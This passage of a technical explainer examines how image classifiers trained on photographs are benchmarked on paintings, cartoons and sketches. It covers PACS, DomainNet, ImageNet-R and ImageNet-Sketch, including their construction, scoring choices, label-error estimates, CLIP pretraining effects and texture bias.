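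With plain training on the pooled pictures, AlexNet correctly named 87.7% of the photographs, 63.3% of the paintings, 63.1% of the cartoons and 54.1% of the sketches. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The network tested on sketches had also trained on cartoons, whose black outlines may have taught it something about lines, so its score doesn't measure how well training on photographs alone prepares a network for sketches.

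### 345 classes in six media

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built the much larger DomainNet. Its six domains are photographs (called "real"), paintings, clipart, sketches, infographics and "quickdraw", which holds 500 drawings per class from the Quick, Draw! game. For the other five, the researchers entered phrases such as "aeroplane painting" into image search engines and downloaded 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results, keeping an image only if two of them agreed on it. That left 423,500 images, which with the 172,500 drawings from the game makes 596,000, although the paper also gives a total of 569,010.

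Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that even after the filtering, at least 5% of the images in several domains are of the opposite kind, such as photographs among the clipart.

Peng and colleagues also trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, on one domain at a time. The table compares its accuracy when trained on DomainNet's photographs and when trained on the same domain as the test images.

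| Test images | Trained on photographs | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Clipart | 48.4% | 69.3% |
| Sketches | 38.8% | 60.7% |
| Infographics | 22.2% | 34.5% |
| Quickdraw | 6.4% | 66.8% |

Infographics and quickdraw both look hard in the middle column, but for different reasons. Infographics are hard even for a network trained on them, probably because the object is often a small item among text and charts. Quickdraw images are about as easy as paintings for a network trained on such drawings, but nearly impossible for one trained on photographs.

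### What each method assumes

Peng and colleagues designed DomainNet for domain adaptation, where the program may train on unlabelled images from the test domain. PACS is meant for domain generalization, where the program can't train on any images from that domain. A museum could use adaptation to sort its own sketches because it already has them, but a company that doesn't know what pictures its users will upload needs generalization.

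Many methods for both tasks try to align features across domains, so that a photographed horse and a painted horse produce similar numbers inside the network. Peng and colleagues add a penalty to the training, which in simplified notation is:

D = Σₖ₌₁,₂ [ meanᵢ ‖E(Xᵢᵏ) − E(Tᵏ)‖ + meanᵢⱼ ‖E(Xᵢᵏ) − E(Xⱼᵏ)‖ ]

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the features of two training domains, T is the features of the unlabelled test domain, and E is an average over images. With k = 1 the formula compares average features, and with k = 2 it compares average squares, which also reflect how widely the features vary. The penalty shrinks as the domains' statistics become more alike.

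The first part of the formula aligns each training domain with the test domain, so it needs test images and can't be used in domain generalization. The second part aligns the training domains with one another and can still be used. On DomainNet, the first part was more effective, giving 39.7% accuracy on its own, compared with 34.4% for the second part alone and 42.6% for both together.

Alignment relies on the classes matching once the overall statistics match. If half the photographs show people but only a tenth of the sketches do, forcing the averages together could push sketched horses towards photographed people. Alignment also hurt accuracy on quickdraw, the most unusual domain. Peng and colleagues' full method correctly classified 6.3% of its images, while plain training on the other five domains pooled reached 13.3%.

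Li and colleagues instead gave each training domain its own network weights, made up of a shared part and a part specific to that domain:

Θᵢ = Θ₀ + Δᵢ

They compressed the weights to keep their number manageable, and for an unseen domain they used only the shared part, Θ₀. This works if the features that photographs, paintings and cartoons have in common are also the ones needed to recognize a sketch. Accuracy on sketches rose from 54.1% with plain training to 57.5%, and the average over the four domains rose by about two points.

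Other methods vary the style of the training pictures. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) repaints them in the style of other images and reports its largest gain on PACS on sketches. MixStyle makes a similar change inside the network. For each kind of feature, it takes the average μ and spread σ of the responses x across one picture and replaces them with a blend from two pictures:

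x′ = σ′ · (x − μ) / σ + μ′

where μ′ = λμ + (1 − λ)μ₂, σ′ is a blend of the same kind, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays the same. The assumption is that style lies in these averages and spreads and the object's identity does not. That is plausible for colour and shading, but no blend of averages will give a cat one oversized ear, so the method has little to offer against the distorted shapes of free-hand sketches.

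### Plain training is hard to beat

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, each with its own network, settings and tuning. To compare them fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

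One of the nine methods was plain training on the pooled domains, called empirical risk minimization. It averaged 85.7% on PACS, above the best published result of 84.5%. The best of the other eight, an alignment method called CORAL, reached 86.0%, but that difference is well within the variation between repeats. On DomainNet, plain training scored 41.2% and the best alternatives 41.8%. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point.

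Li and colleagues' plain training had reached only 67.1% on PACS three years earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute their higher score to the larger ResNet-50 network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which included randomly changing colours and turning a tenth of the pictures grey. Their plain training therefore already discouraged the network from relying on colour, one of the things a sketch lacks. They add that their result does not refute the earlier methods, some of which might also improve with the same care.

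Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose, such as how fast the weights change. In ordinary image classification, researchers choose them on spare images that resemble the test images, but here such images would reveal the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose:

| How the researchers chose the settings | Plain training on PACS |
|---|---|
| Best accuracy on spare images from the training domains | 85.7% |
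| Best average when each training domain in turn was left out | 83.3% |
| Best accuracy on a sample from the test domain | 87.1% |

A new method tuned on test images could appear 1.4 points better than plain training tuned on the training domains, even if it were no better. That gap is more than four times CORAL's advantage. Many earlier papers had not explained how their settings were chosen, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them.

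None of the fair rules is reliable, though. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) notes that versions of a network with high accuracy on the training domains often do badly on the test domain. For instance, a network that relied on colour could do well on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons but fail on sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether it makes sense to expect a network to classify cartoons after seeing only realistic pictures, when the easy solution is to label a few cartoons. Li and colleagues' argument about scarcity answers this objection for rare art styles, but hardly for cartoons of dogs.

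### What the network knew beforehand

In nearly all these experiments the network starts with pretrained weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen many photographs, so they are not an unseen domain even when the researchers leave the PACS photographs out of training. This is probably a large part of why networks always score highest on photographs. Paintings, cartoons and sketches are still mostly new to such a network.

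CLIP changes this, because the web images it was trained on include many renditions. The table gives accuracy on PACS for each left-out domain. The CLIP rows come from *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) and are for an open version of the model trained on 400 million image–text pairs.

| Starting network and method | Photo | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
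|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet), plain training | 87.7% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), plain training | 97.8% | 88.1% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| CLIP, plain training | 91.5% | 83.0% | 92.1% | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| CLIP, MIRO with weight averaging | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 97.0% |

Zero-shot CLIP, with no training on PACS, averaged 97.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on three of the domains lowered its accuracy on the fourth by about 12 points, presumably because adjusting to a few thousand pictures overwrote useful features. MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to the original CLIP's, and weight averaging smooths out the changes during training. Together they scored 97.2%, so on PACS these methods mostly prevent fine-tuning from doing harm.

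DomainNet leaves more room for improvement than PACS. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 59.5% accuracy on DomainNet, and CLIPood, a method that blends fine-tuned weights with the original ones, reached 63.6%.

Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, using weight averaging. It scored 36.3% on PACS and 7.6% on DomainNet, while the same method starting from CLIP scored 94.3% and 58.9%. They conclude that these methods learn little from the training domains alone. The comparison is uneven, because the CLIP network also has a different design, and PACS provides only a few thousand training pictures, which is too few to train a ResNet-50 well in any style.

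### Pictures that CLIP already matched to their names

A single average can hide which test images depend on pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues therefore measured how closely CLIP matched each image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between f(I), CLIP's list of numbers for an image I, and g(T), its list for a sentence T such as "A photo of a dog":

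s = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Images with very low scores were often mislabelled. The researchers checked samples by hand and found wrong labels on 65% of the DomainNet images that scored below 0.05, and on about a third of those between 0.05 and 0.15. They dropped every image below 0.15, which removed 7.6% of DomainNet and 3.1% of PACS. The datasets' true error rates may differ from these two percentages because many of the dropped images had correct labels. In PACS, for example, only 5% of the sampled images between 0.10 and 0.15 were mislabelled. The researchers also dropped the few images that scored above 0.4, because many of them contained the object's written name.

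They then split the remaining images at a score of 0.21, and about 11% of those in PACS fell into the poorly matched group. All the methods were trained on the full, unsplit domains.

| Method, starting from CLIP | PACS, well matched | PACS, poorly matched | DomainNet, well matched | DomainNet, poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 98.5% | 81.4% | 74.9% | 26.3% |
| Plain training | 87.1% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 22.3% |
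| CORAL | 84.3% | 74.1% | 63.3% | 22.3% |
| CLIPood | 97.7% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 33.9% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 98.1% | 87.8% | 78.2% | 33.1% |
| Training that included the test domain | 97.8% | 92.9% | 81.6% | 48.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues take the large drop on poorly matched images as a sign that current methods exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize. For zero-shot CLIP, the drop partly follows from how the images were split, because CLIP picks its answer using the same similarity that defines the split. The poorly matched images are also harder to classify because their objects tend to be smaller and they often contain other distracting things. Some are mislabeled too, including about 11% of the sampled DomainNet images that scored between 0.15 and 0.20. Even a network trained on the test domain correctly classified fewer than half of DomainNet's poorly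 matched images.

The distance from that last row is a fairer measure. On DomainNet, CLIPood scored 15 points below it on poorly matched images and 3 points below it on well-matched ones, which supports the researchers' view. But CLIPood also beat zero-shot CLIP by 7.6 points on the poorly matched images, a larger gain than on the others, so it learned something useful from the training domains.

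Counts of individual PACS images show the same mixed results. Among well-matched images, CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes but made 179 new ones. Among poorly matched images, it corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 mistakes and made 15 new ones. Nearly all the remaining difficulty was in the sketches. CLIPood correctly named at least 96% of the poorly matched photographs, paintings and cartoons, but only 58.3% of the poorly matched sketches.

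The split might separate images that resemble something in CLIP's training data from images that don't. To check, the researchers found the training image most similar to each test image, which was sometimes an exact copy. Splitting the test images by this similarity produced a much smaller accuracy gap, with 97.2% and 95.6% on the two parts of PACS. A similar training image may not help CLIP much if its caption doesn't mention the object.

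Han Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that tests of domain generalization should start from models pretrained without labels or captions, so that no model has already been trained on the names of the test classes. Teterwak and colleagues tested one such model, DINOv2, on PACS. With MIRO and weight averaging, it scored 97.1% on the well-matched images and 85.0% on the poorly matched ones, close to CLIP's scores. Models pretrained this way may still have been trained on drawings.

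### What the classes can show

Four of the seven PACS classes are four-legged animals (dogs, elephants, giraffes and horses). Elephants have trunks and giraffes have very long necks, so telling a dog from a horse is probably the only choice that often depends on subtler proportions. A network could therefore do well on the sketches by using a few crude cues, and a high score is weak evidence that it can recognize distorted shapes in general.

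DomainNet's 345 classes require finer distinctions, though not always useful ones. Cup, mug and coffee cup are separate classes, as are beard, goatee and moustache. A network that recognizes a drawn mug can still be marked wrong because the label is "coffee cup", much as people were with TU-Berlin's seagulls. "Mouse" is listed among the mammals, but a program that described the poorly matched photographs in that class mentioned "a cable connection", so some of them probably show computer mice. Camouflage is a surface pattern with no shape of its own, and a drawing of an octagon is itself an octagon.

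The number of classes also affects which method scores best. Peng and colleagues trained models on DomainNet's paintings, adapted them to its photographs, and raised the number of classes from 20 to 345. Every method's accuracy fell. Self-ensembling was the best method with few classes and the worst with more than 150, so a ranking from PACS may not hold for a dataset with more classes.

Neither dataset shows the same individual object in every medium, so differences in accuracy between domains reflect pose, background and the choice of object as well as style. Comparing a model's accuracy on each domain with that of a model trained on the same domain removes some of this confusion. Quickdraw then shows an unusually large gap, even for CLIP. The best methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested correctly labelled 25.2% of the quickdraw images, while the older ResNet-101 reached 66.8% after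 training on such drawings. Some of that advantage must come from learning the players' stock symbols.

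## How are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch built and scored?

PACS and DomainNet have their own lists of classes, so a network trained on ImageNet needs at least a new last layer before it can be tested on them. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch use ImageNet's classes, so a network that learned those classes from photographs can be tested on either dataset without changes or training on labelled drawings. How to interpret its score depends on how the researchers found the pictures and on scoring rules that can change the result by many points.

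### Searching for "lighthouse cartoon"

ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mostly on the photo-sharing site Flickr for a class name plus a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid online workers then picked out the results that were renditions of the class. Graduate students checked the rest and removed pictures with a wrong label or more than one.

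The researchers left out the other 800 classes for several reasons. Renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are hard to find. With all thousand classes, the workers would also have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Finally, the researchers wanted any mistake to be glaring, and confusing two small terriers is a much smaller error than taking a drawn strawberry for an ambulance.

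This choice favours things that people like to draw, which often have a distinctive outline or a familiar symbol. A good score on ImageNet-R is therefore weak evidence that a classifier could recognize drawings of things people rarely draw, such as radiators.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's makers, describes ImageNet-R as emphasizing shape over texture. That description fits the line drawings and flat cartoons, but it fits embroidery less well because the stitches add a strong texture that differs from the animal's.

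ImageNet-Sketch covers all thousand ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues made it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), to test a training method that discourages networks from relying on small local patterns. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 images per class. They then manually deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes.

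Some classes had fewer than 50 images after cleaning, so Wang and colleagues filled them up with flipped and rotated copies. A classifier that fails on a drawing will often fail on its mirror image too, so these classes provide less evidence than their number of images suggests.

Wang and colleagues give the total as 50,000 images, but *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022) and Volkov and colleagues both report that the released set has 50,889. The original results fit the larger number better. Wang and colleagues report AlexNet's 6,123 correct answers as 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,850.

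The name "ImageNet-Sketch" is a little misleading. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a results page for a large collection of pretrained image networks, describes the contents as sketches and doodles, mostly in one colour, and photographs of them. The artists were not asked to draw from memory or against the clock, as contributors to TU-Berlin and Quick, Draw! were. An image search for "sketch of golden retriever" can return a careful pencil portrait copied from a photograph, with shaded fur and correct proportions. Such a picture tests whether a classifier can recognise an object without colour, but hardly tests whether it can recognise one whose shape is distorted.

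### The same drawings in both sets

Hendrycks and colleagues also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch to ImageNet-R. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they say had been collected incorrectly. ImageNet's entry for that class is "pirate, pirate ship", so the search may have returned drawings of pirates.

ImageNet-Sketch has about 51 images per class, so the remaining 199 classes could have supplied at most about 10,000 drawings, a third of ImageNet-R. The actual number must be lower because the duplicates and black images were removed.

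Because of this overlap, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not independent tests. When a method improves accuracy on both, some of the improvement may come from the same drawings counted twice. The same applies to an average that includes both sets, such as the seven-set average that OpenAI's researchers reported for CLIP.

### Four pictures, five scores

A logit here is the raw score that a classifier gives to a class. Suppose a network produces the logits below for four renditions. In this example, tabby, tiger and lighthouse are among the 200 classes, comic book is among the other 800, and all the remaining classes have logits too low to matter.

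| Picture | Tabby | Tiger | Lighthouse | Comic book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a tabby | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Painting of a tabby | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Plush tabby | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing of a lighthouse | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

If the scoring program considers all thousand classes, the network gets the painting and the lighthouse right and scores 50%. If the program considers only the 200 classes, it ignores the last column, so the cartoon's highest logit is "tabby" and the same network scores 75%.

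The network's apparent confidence changes as well. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With all the classes in the sum, the cartoon's probability is 70% for "comic book" and 26% for "tabby". Removing "comic book" raises the probability of "tabby" to 88%.

The method of averaging also affects the score. Three of the four pictures show tabbies, so an average over images depends mostly on the network's accuracy on tabbies. Calculating accuracy for each class and then averaging those accuracies gives the single lighthouse picture as much weight as the three tabby pictures combined.

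| | Average over images | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers allowed | 50% | 67% |
| Only the 200 answers allowed | 75% | 83% |

For ImageNet-Sketch, the two averages should be almost equal because its classes were meant to have the same number of images. ImageNet-R has a mean of 150 images per class, and its two averages can differ when some classes have many more images than others.

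Rewording the class names can produce a fifth score. CLIP and similar models compute each logit from a sentence describing the class, so a new sentence gives a new logit. "A photo of a tabby" is ambiguous, because tabby is also a kind of silk. If "a plush tabby cat" raised the plush toy's tabby logit from 4 to 6 without changing the other logits, the model would get all four pictures right when choosing among the 200 classes.

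Two of ImageNet's classes are officially called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Volkov and colleagues' annotators found that the official names often misdescribed the pictures, and rewrote them where necessary. Two papers that word the classes differently can therefore report different accuracies for the same CLIP model on the same images. Prompts that mention plush toys or origami also rely on knowing what the test contains, and they give CLIP a hint that a network trained only on photographs doesn't get.

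### How much the answer list matters in practice

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect of the answer list on real photographs, using the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, another test set derived from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 classified 10,000 validation images, and Guo counted those it got wrong with low confidence in all ten crops. The share fell from 6.9% with a thousand possible answers to 2.3% with 200. The effect could well be larger on renditions, since a network trained without cartoons is less likely to rank the right class above the 800 excluded classes.

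*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) states that it scores such test sets by taking the most probable class among those in the set. Many readers, however, will never see the rule behind a score. Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment*, a copy of the front page of ImageNet-R's official code repository, gives the number of classes and images and the types of rendition, but no scoring rule.

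Common software doesn't settle the question either. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, stores each ImageNet-R label as a number from 0 to 999, its position on ImageNet's full list. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023) converts the 200 classes to the same positions. The label for a lighthouse then matches the network's output for a lighthouse, but the network can still choose any of the other 800 classes. Excluding them takes a separate step. Apple's *base_imagenet_shift_dataset.py* (2024) sets the number of classes to 1,000 and doesn't include that step, though another part of the program could. Anyone who leaves it out will get a lower score than a paper that allowed only the 200 classes, and may wrongly conclude that the network is worse.

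Some papers also test on only part of ImageNet-R. To save computing time, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses only the classes that belong to a 100-class version of ImageNet, with ten images from each, for a total of at most 1,000 images. For a model that is right about half the time, chance alone shifts the score on a sample of 1,000 by up to about three points in either direction in 95% of samples. A two-point difference between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Scores on this subset also aren't comparable with scores on all 30,000 images.

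The accuracy gap also depends on the choice of photographs. ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, 56 points higher than on ImageNet-R itself. It scores about 76% on photographs of all thousand classes, and using that figure would wrongly shrink the gap to about 40 points. *Validation and Benchmark Results* therefore uses photographs of the matching 200 classes for ImageNet-R and of all thousand for ImageNet-Sketch.

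The two gaps are hard to compare even when both are calculated properly. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time with ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 0.1% of the time with ImageNet-Sketch's thousand. ImageNet-Sketch also includes all the closely related classes that Hendrycks and colleagues avoided. A larger drop on ImageNet-Sketch would therefore not show that sketches are harder to recognize than paintings or toys.

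### Is it a cat or a comic book?

A rendition can belong to one ImageNet class and show something from another, because a few classes name things that carry pictures or imitate other objects, including comic books, book jackets, jigsaw puzzles and teddy bears. In the invented example, the network called a cartoon tabby a comic book, which is correct if the picture is a panel from a comic.

Volkov and colleagues ran into this problem when they relabelled ImageNet's validation images. Their annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. The researchers decided to label the object as what it imitates and mark it separately as a rendition. They also accept any correct label when a picture has several. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have one label per picture, which names the depicted object, so a classifier that answers with the medium is marked wrong.

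Limiting the answers to ImageNet-R's 200 classes removes this conflict whenever the name of the medium is not among them, but it also hides a difference between networks. One network may recognize the cat but give the comic a higher score, while another may detect only flat colours and black lines. Both might be marked wrong when choosing among a thousand classes and right when choosing among 200.

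ImageNet-Sketch has no such protection, and its pictures can also show two objects from the list. Wang and colleagues describe a picture labelled "red wine" that AlexNet classified as a goblet. They attribute the error to a misleading local pattern, although they acknowledge that the picture does show part of a goblet. Under Volkov and colleagues' rule, "goblet" would probably have counted as correct. Either name also counts under their rule when two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". A standard test on ImageNet-Sketch accepts only one, so even a perfect classifier has to guess which name the searcher typed.

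Other labels can't be recovered from the drawing. ImageNet has separate classes for toy, miniature and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, and a drawing of a poodle on blank paper doesn't show scale. ImageNet also has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green, but the sketches are black and white. The lack of color also removes the most obvious difference between red foxes and grey foxes.

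Even photographs can be this hard to label. Volkov and colleagues had a picture of a snake that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper, a species that looks almost the same as the American sidewinder. They identified the snake by tracing the photograph online to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A sketch of the same snake may have no place or owner to trace, and the only evidence for its label may be the text near it on a web page.

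For such classes, the people who cleaned ImageNet-Sketch could check that a picture showed a small terrier, but often not that it showed a Norfolk terrier. A classifier that mislabels such a picture may still have recognized everything the artist drew. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch therefore depends on both object recognition and knowledge of breeds and species, and the highest achievable score is well below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, because the dataset doesn't record which drawings have too little detail to identify the class.

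### How many labels are wrong?

Nobody has relabelled either set by hand, but Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors from the answers of two very different models. They used GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, the latter trained on images and text as CLIP was. A label is suspect when two such different models agree on another answer.

The models can also be wrong together, though. To find out how often this happens, the researchers used ImageNet's validation photographs, for which they had new and better labels. They took the photographs on which the two models agreed and counted how often the shared answer was wrong. Their estimate for a derived test set is then:

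N = (e_test − e_photo) × A

Here A is the number of test images on which the models agree, e_test is the share of those images where the agreed answer differs from the label, and e_photo is the share of agreed answers that were wrong on photographs of the same classes.

| | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 30,000 | 50,889 |
| Images on which the two models agreed (A) | 22,622 | 33,120 |
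| Agreed answer contradicts the label (e_test) | 4.99% | 13.38% |
| Agreed answer is wrong on photographs (e_photo) | 2.97% | 4.74% |
| Estimated wrong labels (N) | 456 | 2,861 |
| Share of all images | 1.5% | 5.6% |

The difference between the two sets makes sense because ImageNet-R went through two rounds of checking and leaves out the classes that are easiest to confuse. Some of its 456 errors may come from the drawings taken from ImageNet-Sketch.

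Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds because the formula counts no errors among the images on which the models disagree. Those images make up a quarter of ImageNet-R and more than a third of ImageNet-Sketch, and they may well have more wrong labels than the rest. But the numbers could also be too high, because the formula relies on the assumption that the models are wrong together as often on drawings as on photographs, and Volkov and colleagues' results show that both models do worse on renditions. If both models mistake a badly drawn wolf for a husky, the formula counts the correct label "wolf" as an error.

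The scoring also differs, because a shared answer on the photographs counts as right if it names any labelled object in the picture, while the derived sets have only one label per image. If both models classify the picture of red wine as "goblet", their shared answer won't match the label, even though the label isn't wrong. So it is safer to read 1.5% and 5.6% as rough estimates than as strict minimums.

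Label errors on this scale hardly matter for a network like AlexNet, which got 88% of ImageNet-Sketch wrong, but they matter much more for strong models. If 5.6% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 90% by the official labels has at most about 4 points of genuine mistakes, assuming it never matches a wrong label by luck. Differences of a point or two between such models could come from the labels alone.

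### Why ImageNet-Hard looks so much worse

Guo found far more errors among the sketches in another collection, ImageNet-Hard. It consists of 10,980 images from seven ImageNet-style datasets that a CLIP model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Half come from ImageNet. The rest include sketches, renditions and photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions.

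One annotator labelled 200 of these other images without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 143 of them, and 41% of those had a wrong label. The rate was 34% for the sketches and 66% for ObjectNet. The annotator had missed four of 14 wrong labels on test images with known answers. Correcting for this raises the overall rate to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 40–90%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a third of ImageNet-Sketch is mislabelled. A model can fail on a picture because the picture is hard or because the label is wrong, and a collection of failures gathers both kinds. Guo describes the effect with a simple equation:

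θ = π · c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the original set, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images kept. The selection keeps a share f of all images and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones. If it keeps wrongly labelled images more often than others, c is larger than f, so θ is larger than π.

Guo measured the strength of the effect by applying ImageNet-Hard's rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, 11.1% of which are mislabelled. The rule kept 3.3% of the photographs, and 53.6% of those were mislabelled. By the equation, it must have kept about 16% of the mislabelled photographs and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

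If the same rates apply to ImageNet-Sketch and 5.6% of its labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, the wrongly labelled sketches that the rule keeps would make up about 0.9% of the set, and the correctly labelled ones 1.6%. A little over 35% of the sketches kept would then have wrong labels, close to the 34% that the annotator found. The match is partly luck, because CLIP probably fails on a larger share of correctly labelled sketches than of correctly labelled photographs, and the annotator's figure comes from a small sample. But it shows that Guo's high rate and Volkov and colleagues' much lower one can both be right.

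For the same reason, it matters that the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were not chosen because models misclassified them. In its description of ImageNet-R, TensorFlow says that only images that ResNet-50 models fail to classify were kept. That sentence fits ImageNet-A, on which a typical ResNet-50 scores 0%, and was probably copied from there by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such step for ImageNet-R, and ResNet-50 classifies more than a third of its images correctly.

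## Why do networks trained on photographs fail on drawings?

Wrong labels and ambiguous classes can explain only a few points of ResNet-50's 56-point drop in accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Most of the drop must come from what the network learned from photographs. The best-known explanation is texture bias, a classifier's tendency to follow surface pattern rather than shape when the two conflict.

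A convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over a picture, can do well on ImageNet without using the shape of whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report results for BagNets, which process a picture only in small squares and cannot learn how distant parts are arranged. A BagNet using squares 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, had the right label among its five best guesses for 86.4% of photographs. The figure was 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 70.0% for a BagNet using squares only 9 pixels wide. Ordinary networks may not work this way, but training on ImageNet does little to make them learn anything else.

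### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first converted 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into greyscale pictures, black silhouettes and edge drawings. Four networks recognized the greyscale pictures well but did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. The networks may have needed the texture that silhouettes and edge drawings lack, or they may do badly on any picture that looks very unlike a photograph.

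To separate these explanations, the researchers used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one object and the natural-looking texture of another. One picture showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

The full set has 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape and a texture from 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers left out the images whose shape and texture came from the same category, and calculated:

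shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape, and nₜ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another ten people often chose the shape even when the researchers told them to ignore it and choose the texture. The networks' preference for texture isn't fixed by their design, since the same ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after training on photographs with repainted textures.

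### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a network has become worse at recognizing textures.

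Many of the images are also hard to make out. In one, elephant skin covers a keyboard so completely that the keyboard is no longer visible. When Kim and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to 88 people, agreement among them was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The results here depend on the list of permitted answers, as they do for ImageNet-R. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on photographs. When the networks could choose from their full list of classes, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, on average. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one. Texture answers were more common than shape answers with both lists, but about three-quarters of the answers from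 the full list matched neither cue.

### Silhouettes, outlines and a scrambled camel

Another test from the same period gave a less clear result. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects and showed them to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The network's top prediction matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. It classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet, and its next predictions were "nail" and "hook".

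The researchers also compared the probabilities the network gave to the two relevant labels. The texture's label scored higher for 17 of the 20 animals but only 6 of the 20 manufactured objects. Fur and skin vary less within a species than upholstery does among sofas, which may be why the network learned to use texture more for animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, overstates these results when it says that the networks classified such pictures by texture.

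Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 plain black silhouettes and on outlines of the same silhouettes. The correct label was among the network's top five for 20 of the silhouettes but only three of the outlines. Missing texture cannot explain the difference, because the contours were the same and neither version had any texture.

The network may have treated the black line as an object or a surface marking instead of a boundary. On a separate set of 40 outline drawings, its top guess was never right, and "envelope" was among its top five guesses for 19 of them. An envelope with writing on it is also white with thin black lines. Colour affected even the recognition of silhouettes. When the shapes were red on white, the number recognized fell from 20 to nine, and the network guessed "fire engine" for a red cannon.

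To find out what kind of shape the network did use, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognize and altered them in two ways. In one version, they rearranged the parts of the object, such as a camel. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge.

| | Parts rearranged | Jagged edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right label among top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
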